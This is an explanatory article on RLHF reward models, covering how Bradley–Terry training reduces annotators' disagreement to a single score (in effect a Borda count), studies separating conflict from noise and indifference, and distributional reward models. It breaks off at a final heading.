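# Reward models that keep conflict separate from uncertainty

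## How does an ordinary reward model turn disagreement into one number?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers use the scores to train the system towards outputs that people prefer. The usual reward model gives each output a single number, which can't record people's disagreement about which outputs are better. A response that half the public loves and half hates can get the same score as one the model has almost no evidence about.

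Researchers have proposed several ways to keep those two situations apart. Some replace the number with a probability distribution. Others give a separate score for each principle or group of people, or borrow from logics that track evidence for and against a claim separately. All of these proposals change part of the same standard procedure.

### From judgements to behaviour

The procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and turns it into a finished system in four steps.

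The first step is to collect preference pairs. An annotator, either a person or a model standing in for one, sees a prompt with two responses and judges which is better. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle and so forces a choice. Developers usually discard the extra detail before training. Lambert notes that they still reduced the eight-point answers to a binary signal, so "much better" and "slightly better" became the same label.

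Next, if several annotators judged the same pair, the developer can keep each vote as a separate training example or keep only the majority verdict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training methods combine people's preferences, finds that many prominent systems take the majority vote and treat the disagreement as noise. Often there are no votes to merge at this stage, because each response typically appears in only one comparison, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out. The network then merges the labels during training, as it learns from similar pairs that different people labelled.

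The third step is to fit the reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer, or head, that produces one number $r$ for each response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, turns the difference between two such scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference, or margin, matters. Adding ten to every score changes nothing. A margin of zero means a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 means 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' judgements as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

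$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

Last comes the training of the policy, which is the language model that people will actually use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Under ideal conditions the result has a simple form, which Halpern and colleagues give as

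$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the push towards reward. A margin of $m$ between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\beta m}$. When $\beta$ is large, a small gap in reward becomes a large gap in behaviour.

### What a probability of one half can mean

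Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that the friend's partner is cheating. Response A advises telling the friend, and response B advises staying out of it. Of a hundred annotators, fifty choose each response. An ordinary reward model fits that vote best with a margin of zero between the two rewards, which gives a probability of 0.5 that an annotator prefers A. Several other situations would produce the same output.

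- The public may be split. Fifty people firmly believe that the friend deserves to know, fifty believe just as firmly that outsiders should keep quiet, and all of them would answer the same way next week. This is conflict: substantial, lasting support on both sides of a judgement. The sides can be different annotators or different principles, here honesty and discretion.
- Everyone may think the two responses equally good. That is indifference. If the interface has no button for a tie, people pick one arbitrarily and the votes come out about even.
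- The votes may be noise, meaning variation in what the same annotator would answer if asked the same question again. Tired annotators who skim both responses produce a 50–50 vote, and on a second asking about half of them switch.
- Perhaps nobody judged this pair, or any pair like it. The network computes two scores anyway, and they happen to come out equal. This is ignorance: uncertainty from too little evidence, which more data would reduce.

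A developer who knew which case applied would respond differently to each. More labels reduce ignorance, and clearer instructions or repeated questions help with noise. Indifference needs no fix. With conflict, more labels only measure the split more precisely. Ignorance also doesn't always produce a probability of 0.5. The network could give an unfamiliar pair a margin of 2, and the resulting 0.88 would look the same as an 88% majority established by many labels.

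The ambiguity persists when one response gets more votes. Suppose 70 annotators choose A and 30 choose B. If the model predicts A with probability $p$, the average loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The margin is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The reward model learns this same margin whether a firm minority of 30% will object whenever the chatbot gives response A, or everybody leans weakly towards A and picks it seven times out of ten.

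The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with both readings. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each annotator answers consistently but has a personal bias, so all the randomness comes from which annotator is judging. They add that a different derivation gives the same formula with the randomness in the act of judging.

Majority labels discard more information and can make a contested question look nearly settled, because a 70–30 vote and a 99–1 vote produce the same verdict. Suppose panels of five, drawn from the 70–30 public, judge many pairs like this one, and the developer keeps only each panel's verdict. If the panellists answer independently, A wins in about 84% of panels, and the reward model fits a margin of 1.64 instead of the 0.85 it would fit to the individual votes. Larger panels increase the margin further. For a single pair with a single verdict, a wider margin always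 lowers the loss, so the margin is limited only by the influence of other examples and by limits on training, such as the common practice of passing through the data once.

### The voting rule inside the loss

A prompt has many possible responses, and the reward model has to place them all on one scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that scale measures when annotators disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not see, such as who the annotator was or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful response. Their theorem is that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average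 chance of beating the alternatives:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, and a response's comparison with itself counts as one half.

When the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted win probabilities for a response, summed over all its opponents, equal its win rates in the data, summed the same way. Otherwise, a small change to the response's score would reduce the loss. Raising a response's score raises its predicted chance of beating every opponent, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the data followed the model. The 2023 paper applied the result to human feedback, where the data often do not follow the model.

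*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people ranking three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model trained on these votes would score red highest, although three of the five people put blue first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two, so including a colour that nobody ranked first changes the order of the other two. This matters for language models because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the candidate responses to a prompt often include many near-duplicates, and their number can shift the scores.

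The merging step looks like data cleaning, but it also changes which option wins among the same five people. If the developer reduces each pair to its majority verdict before training, the rule becomes Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests, so it ranks first.

Voters can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extend this point to RLHF. If the three supporters of blue falsely rank red last, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so blue wins.

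### Who loses when the number is an average of votes

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that this majority could be 80%, but they assign no utilities to the outcomes, so the values here are illustrative. A low-income student gains 10 from the grant information, a high-income student loses 1 by having to read past it, and the other content is worth 0 to everyone.

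The average utility of giving the grant information is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, which is above 0. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it a margin of $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39, relative to the alternative. A policy that initially offered the two kinds of content equally often would offer the grant information 20% of the time with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 3$, the odds would fall to 1 to 64, and the information would appear in about 1.5% of answers. If the benefit had been 1,000 instead of 10, the votes, the margin and the policy would all have been the same.

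The learned ranking can also go wrong when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair, as the paper shows with three options. Option *a* has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, an average of 6. Option *b* has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, an average of 2.8. Option *c* has a utility of 2 for everyone. 60% of people prefer *a* to each of the others, and 90% prefer *b* to *c*. The Borda counts are 0.57 for *a* and 0.60 for *b*, so *b* gets the highest reward even though its average utility is less than half that of *a*.

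No algorithm can fully fix this from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options and two equally large groups. Option *a* is worth 0 to everyone. In the first case, *b* is worth 3 to one group and −1 to the other, so its average is 1 and it is better than *a*. In the second case, *b* is worth 1 and −3, so its average is −1 and it is worse. The vote splits 50–50 in both cases, however many people the developer asks, so any algorithm that always gives the same answer for the same data must be wrong in one of them.

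The Borda theorem describes an idealised reward model, which has unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and can set each score freely. In a real network, all the scores share parameters, and the fit can be worse than Borda. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model on fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

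### The case for a single score

There are still good reasons to use a single score. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model is meant to identify better responses, so it only needs to rank them correctly. A policy has to produce some response, and whoever trains it must rank the candidates even when people disagree about them.

How far that argument applies depends on how developers use the scores. Generating sixteen responses and keeping the one with the highest score uses only the order. Policy training with a penalty also uses the gaps between scores. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. The order also doesn't show which pairs need more labels and which need a decision by a person.

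Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, given a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Ordinary mistakes in judging which of two explanations is clearer may come close to meeting these conditions. The college-aid case is far from meeting them, because opinions vary widely about the grant information and not at all about the alternative. Halpern and colleagues criticize the single score but accept that such methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

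Borda count is also a defensible way to settle a dispute. It ranks responses that do well against many alternatives above polarising ones, which is roughly what many people want from a compromise. Critics usually complain that it favours bland responses.

An ordinary reward model is also convenient to build and test. The head is one small linear layer, and the loss takes a few lines of code. To test the model, developers hold back some preference pairs and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls this accuracy a proxy for a proxy, since what matters is how the policy behaves after training. Accuracy is also averaged over all pairs, so a model can score well overall and still do badly on the divisive ones. But testing a model meant to measure how far people disagree would be more expensive, because it would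 require several annotators for every pair. Most preference data have only one comparison per response, and a single comparison can't show disagreement.

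## What can disagreement mean, and can the data show which meaning applies?

A few public datasets contain several judgements of every preference pair, so researchers can count how often annotators disagree and look for reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two of them. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and judged one significantly better, slightly better, or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* treats a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

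They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This rule picks out 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A stricter rule, which requires significant preferences on both sides, picks out 11% and 15%. The original release of HelpSteer2 omits many of these pairs because its creators had removed those with high disagreement.

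### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each, to test whether they could apply the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
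| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Task underspecification | Which reading of a vague prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response has a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
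| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How expert a reader to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Much of the disagreement is about style. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and annotators disagreed about which was better. Disputes about harm and refusal are common in MultiPref and almost absent from HelpSteer2, so the mix of causes varies a lot between datasets.

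The labels are moderately reproducible. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when labellers counted as agreeing only if they named exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

A harder problem with reading causes off the text is that almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a reader who looks for a reason to disagree will usually find one, even if an annotator simply clicked the wrong button. Slips could also account for much of the 39%. Suppose that all annotators agree on which response is better, but each picks the wrong one 12% of the time. A panel of four would then split on about 40% of pairs ($1 - 0.88^4 \approx 0.40$), although nobody really disagrees. Pairs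 with significant preferences on both sides are harder to explain as slips.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors from what it calls human label variation. Errors come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and better training and clearer guidelines reduce them. Variation comes from real ambiguity and differences between people, and it persists despite these measures. The paper takes the figures from *Diverging Preferences* to mean that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements, but *Diverging Preferences* claims only that factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influenced over 75% of them. That influence doesn't rule out error, because an annotator swayed by a long response might still choose differently the next day, and finding out requires asking the same person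 again.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same questions at different times, their answers on several political issues had only a low correlation. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful prompts were. When one annotator had rated two very similar items, the researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 20% of 683 such cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

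In 44 of the PRISM inconsistencies, an annotator gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt, with an average gap of 35 points. One annotator scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no preference to report, and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. Four looked like failures to read or understand the task, and one like a real view that had not yet settled. The researchers classified the cases partly by content, since a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Their finding that content predicts the class therefore follows partly from their definitions.

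Wording also affected ratings. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts with the same request in different words, and in 17% of 281 comparisons, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

These contradictions did not cancel out. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

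Removing annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, because smaller panels give less stable majorities, so that figure doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original labels were wrong. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity, because an annotator who gives every prompt the top score can never contradict themselves. And if permissive annotators contradict themselves more often, filtering for consistency disproportionately removes their point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

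Developers can't easily screen out these annotators in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. The contradictions also persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention isn't the full explanation.

Consistent disagreement can also be mistaken for a difference in values when annotators are only interpreting a word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may give the same answer every time, so asking them again would not reveal the problem, but a clearer question could remove the disagreement.

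### Conflict within one person

The annotator who rated the answer about Kanye West may have had two good reasons that pulled in opposite directions: the answer was balanced, and it was also evasive. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with a weight. For a choice between A and B, they add up the weighted support for A and the weighted support for B, and keep the two totals separate:

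$$\text{strength} = s_A + s_B, \qquad \text{decisiveness} = s_A - s_B$$

If the strength is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the strength reaches the threshold but the decisiveness is small relative to it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a clear preference. In the paper's example of conflict, a runaway trolley will hit either your mother or a thousand strangers. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, you are indifferent.

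A single score difference cannot distinguish conflict from indifference. In the question about the friend's cheating partner, suppose, with invented numbers, that honesty gives 0.45 in favour of telling the friend and discretion gives 0.40 in favour of staying out of it. The strength is 0.85 and the decisiveness is 0.05. For two responses that differ by one comma, with support of 0.05 and 0, the strength and the decisiveness are both 0.05. If a person counts as indifferent when the strength is below 0.2, and as in conflict when the strength is at least 0.2 but the decisiveness is less than a fifth of it, this person is in conflict about the friend and indifferent about the comma. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the two cases alike. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case of their own in which all the evidence reduces to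 one score difference.

A conflicted person who has to choose will look like a noisy annotator if they pick at random, or like a firm supporter of telling the friend if they always put honesty first. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that habits like these led to large errors on some measures of what a system had learned about the person and modest errors on others. Letting the simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when one button covered both conflict and indifference.

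A person can also seem inconsistent because the question is too narrow. Someone who wants a system to spread its harms fairly across groups can't say what it should do in one case without knowing what it does in the others. Their answers may vary with what they assume about those other cases, even though their principle stays the same.

### What the annotators are for

When annotators have made up their minds and still disagree, the split can mean different things depending on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' judgement, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority over the system. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators call a response harmful, 30 call it harmless, and all of them would give the same answer again.

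If the annotators are extensions of the designer, their job is to answer as the designer would. The split then means one side has misunderstood what the designer wants, and the designer can settle the matter, even by overruling the 70. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, states this aim explicitly: "we are aligning to our preferences". OpenAI's researchers tested how often prospective annotators agreed with the researchers' own labels, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Measuring agreement and keeping the majority label both make sense for this purpose.

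When annotators judge a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, they need relevant knowledge, and a split means that some of them are mistaken. A majority verdict may be defensible here because a large group of independent judges, each right more often than not, will usually reach the correct answer. But annotators can also give evidence about what the public thinks. In that case, the 70–30 split is what the developer wanted to learn, and recording only "harmful" would discard most of it.

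On the authority view, the annotators are like a small legislature. Their votes count because they represent the people the system will affect, so they can disagree without anyone being mistaken. The open question is which decision procedure would be fair to the 30. Coyne notes that majority rule is a common default, especially when a minority on one issue can win on others, but that developers need a moral argument for it. When annotators speak for the public or exercise authority, high agreement isn't a sign of quality, because a representative group can be expected to disagree.

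Some of the roles annotators can play conflict with each other. A developer can't appoint annotators as independent representatives and then drop those who disagree with the company. Providing evidence and holding authority are more compatible roles. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were chosen at random from the community.

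Vague instructions can create disagreement about the annotator's role. The InstructGPT instructions told annotators to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whose standard to use. One annotator might apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third the views of the public. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The developer has to decide which role applies, because no statistic computed from the votes can settle it, but whether a split is lasting is an empirical question.

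### What anonymous votes leave open

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which kinds of data can show what a disagreement means. In its model, each annotator has stable probabilities of preferring A, preferring B, or having neither preference for a given pair of responses. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and responses that the annotator can't compare. Annotators must choose A or B, so an annotator with neither preference flips a fair coin. The developer sees the votes but not who cast them.

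Code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The model then has three quantities for each pair:

- $\mu$ is the average preference, which equals the share of votes for A minus the share for B.
- $\tau$ is persistent disagreement. Each annotator has a personal average over imagined repetitions of the question, and $\tau$ is the variance of those averages across annotators.
- $\alpha$ is the hidden share of "neither" answers.

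The probability of a vote for A is $(1+\mu)/2$, so enough votes will determine $\mu$. The votes only bound the other two quantities. The hidden share $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to $1-|\mu|$. For a given $\alpha$, $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to $1-\mu^2-\alpha$.

The upper limits hold because an annotator who has neither preference some of the time can lean towards A or B only in the remaining time. Saravanan and colleagues construct the extremes to show that every value within the limits is possible. A population of identical annotators has $\tau = 0$. A population in which some always prefer A, some always prefer B and the rest never prefer either has the largest possible $\tau$. Mixing the two populations produces every value in between without changing the votes.

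In a 70–30 vote, $\mu = 0.4$. If everybody leans weakly towards A, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both 0, but if there is a firm minority of 30%, $\tau = 0.84$. The same vote also fits a population in which 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, if half of that 60% happen to pick A and bring the total to 70%.

If two populations produce the same votes, any test that uses only the votes must be wrong at least half the time for one of them, and collecting a million more anonymous votes would not help. This matters when the right response differs between the populations. Saravanan and colleagues give three possible responses: average out the noise, tailor the system to different people, or go back and ask more.

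### Asking the same person twice

A repeated question separates noise from lasting disagreement. Let $p$ be one annotator's probability of choosing A, and now code A as 1 and B as 0. If the two answers are independent once the annotator is fixed, that annotator chooses A both times with probability $p^2$. Averaged over annotators, this is $E[p^2]$. Two different annotators, picked at random, both choose A with probability $(E[p])^2$. The covariance between one person's two answers is the difference:

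$$\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = E[p^2] - (E[p])^2 = \text{Var}(p)$$

It measures how much annotators differ from one another, with each person's own wavering removed.

Suppose half the annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The vote is 50–50. The average of $p^2$ is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$, and subtracting $0.5^2 = 0.25$ gives a covariance of 0.16. An annotator in either group gives the same answer twice with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If all annotators choose at random instead, the vote is still 50–50, but repeat answers match only half the time and the covariance is 0. With the +1 and −1 coding, the covariance is four times as large, so the first population has $\tau = 0.64$.

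Asking an annotator the same question again can't show whether their preference changes at random or they have no preference and flip a coin. An option to abstain can, because only an annotator with no preference will use it. A dataset still needs repeats to distinguish two firm camps from people whose preferences change at random, since neither group abstains.

| Population | Votes for A | Repeat answers match | Covariance | Abstain if allowed |
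|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, choosing A with probability 0.9 or 0.1 | 50% | 82% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The argument assumes that the two answers are independent, but they may not be if the annotator remembers the first. An annotator who picks at random, remembers the choice and repeats it a minute later will seem to have a completely firm preference. The argument also makes the strong assumption that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If nobody has a preference but 70% click whichever response appears first, the vote will be 70–30 in favor of that response. When the size of such a bias is unknown, forced votes no longer identify even the average preference.

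The method also can't show why a disagreement lasts. Stable differences in how people interpret "helpful" raise the covariance just as stable differences in values do. Conflict within one person may not raise it at all. If everyone is torn between honesty and discretion and resolves the conflict at random, the covariance is 0, even though every annotator finds the question hard.

### What a dataset has to record

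A dataset that can identify lasting disagreement needs more than a verdict for each pair:

- Every vote should stay separate and carry a pseudonym for the annotator, so that researchers can link answers from the same person. Xu and colleagues point out that HelpSteer2 at first provided only average scores and later added the individual ones.
- Some annotators should answer the same question again, after enough time to forget their first answer. The dataset should also record the order of the responses, which should vary at random.
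- Annotators need separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't decide between them". Saravanan and colleagues prove that a single button for both gives only their combined share.
- The exact instructions belong in the dataset too, including whether annotators should apply company policy, their own judgement or the public's view. Interviews or comparisons across groups can then check how people understood the criteria.

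Doing this for every pair would be very expensive. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right choice between averaging, tailoring and asking more. For one pair whose true values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie at least 0.2 from the cut-offs, 95% confidence in the worst case requires about 3,800 annotators who answer twice, 15,300 separate forced votes and 240 answers with an option to abstain. Their simulations gave reliable results with 512 forced votes per pair and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds of response, but MultiPref has only four votes per pair.

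Estimating an average over many pairs takes far fewer votes per pair than estimating each pair separately. Two answers from the same annotator match more often than answers from two different annotators, and the gap equals twice the covariance. In the example with two camps, it is 82% minus 50%, or 32 percentage points. One repeat and one vote from a second annotator give a very rough estimate of this gap for a single pair, but the errors average out over thousands of pairs. A developer could therefore learn how much of the disagreement in a dataset is lasting without learning which pairs are contested. To identify those pairs, a model would have to generalise from similar ones.

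## What does a distribution over rewards preserve?

A distributional reward model reads one response and outputs a range of possible scores for it, with a probability for each. If annotators gave conflicting judgements of similar responses in the training data, the range should be wide. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach, called distributional preference learning, in the same 2023 paper as their Borda count theorem. They wanted to detect hidden context from the comparisons alone, without a record of who judged each pair or by what standard.

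### Two forms of the distribution

In the mean-and-variance form, the head has two outputs for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which together describe a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The model treats the scores of A and B as independent draws from their two curves. The difference between the scores is then Gaussian too, and A scores higher with probability

$$P(A > B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

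where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the chosen response as A. To match a 70–30 vote, the fraction has to be about 0.52. An ordinary reward model can only get there by adjusting the gap between two scores, but this one can also keep a large gap and widen the curves.

In the categorical form, the head gives a probability to each of ten scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The loss adds up the probability of every combination in which the chosen response scores higher, and counts ties as half:

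$$\text{loss} = -\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i(A)\, p_j(B)\, w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_i > u_j \\ 1/2 & \text{if } u_i = u_j \\ 0 & \text{if } u_i < u_j \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i(A)$ is the probability that A has score $u_i$.

The width of these distributions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the answers that more data would not remove. It is not meant to measure ignorance, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it need not shrink even with unlimited data. Both conflict and noise add to the width, because their definition of hidden context includes an annotator's passing errors and whims. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes on a pair can't separate conflict from noise, so a different head can't separate them either.

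To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted the $r^2$ of ordinary regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

$\text{Var}(\mu)$ is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within one response's distribution. If $\text{Var}(\mu)$ is 3 and $\sigma^2$ averages 1, the visible text accounts for 75% of the variation and hidden context for the other 25%.

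### The 2023 experiments

The first test used options numbered from 0 to 1 and a hidden coin flip. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number or nothing, depending on the coin, so their average value was also their own number. An ordinary model's scores followed the Borda count instead of these averages. The distributional models gave wide distributions to the options whose value depended on the coin.

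The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two sets differed so much that a model could predict the objective from the prompt, even after the sets were combined. To hide the objective, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The conflict in this test is therefore partly artificial, and it is between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people.

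The distributional models had a lower $r^2$ on the combined labels than on either set alone. With the mean-and-variance form, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combination. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An $r^2$ of 0.53 could therefore indicate two objectives in the first form or one in the second, so a developer would need a comparison dataset to interpret it. To stabilise training, the researchers gave the categorical model a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which may explain some of its lower values.

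They then took 187 adversarial prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Training labels | Model | Score used | Harmful response first | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Ordinary | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Ordinary | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
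| Combined | Ordinary | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined | Mean-and-variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Combined | Mean-and-variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined | Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined | Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when responses were ranked by their mean scores. The improvement came from ranking responses by their 1% quantile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. A harmful answer could have a high mean because it was helpful, but a low quantile because the two objectives disagreed about it. With this ranking, the categorical model made 25 mistakes, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The mean-and-variance model improved by only nine cases.

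### Two camps and one broad spread

The low quantile worked here, but it isn't a test for conflict. Suppose 100 people score a response from 1 to 9. They might split into two opposed camps that give it 3 and 7, or their scores might spread out around a neutral middle.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
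| Broad spread | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Both publics have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so a mean-and-variance model that fits them perfectly gives the same output for both. Yet nobody in the first public gives a near-neutral score (4 to 6), while 52 people in the second do. A categorical model with nine levels could reproduce either row.

Reducing the row to a quantile loses the difference again, or even reverses it. The 1% quantile is 3 for the two camps and 1 for the broad spread, so a cautious developer would penalise the broad spread more, even though that public is milder. At the 30% quantile the values are 3 and 4, so the camps score lower.

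Whether a categorical model can learn the right row from comparisons depends on the rival responses. Against a rival that everyone scores 5, the response wins 50% of the time in both publics, counting a tie as half a win. Against a rival that everyone scores 6, it still wins 50% of the time with the two camps but only 32% with the broad spread. A series of such rivals, each with a different agreed score, would reveal the whole distribution. Real datasets rarely provide them, and people disagree about the rivals too, so the network has to infer the shape from similar responses.

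Some distributions can't represent opposed camps. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy directly on preference pairs and replaces the usual fixed preference strength $\beta$ with a distribution. Every value of $\beta$ is positive, so every draw favours the same response and only the strength varies. When 30 people out of 100 vote the other way, the model can only treat them as weak supporters of the majority's choice.

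### Fixing the scale with anchors

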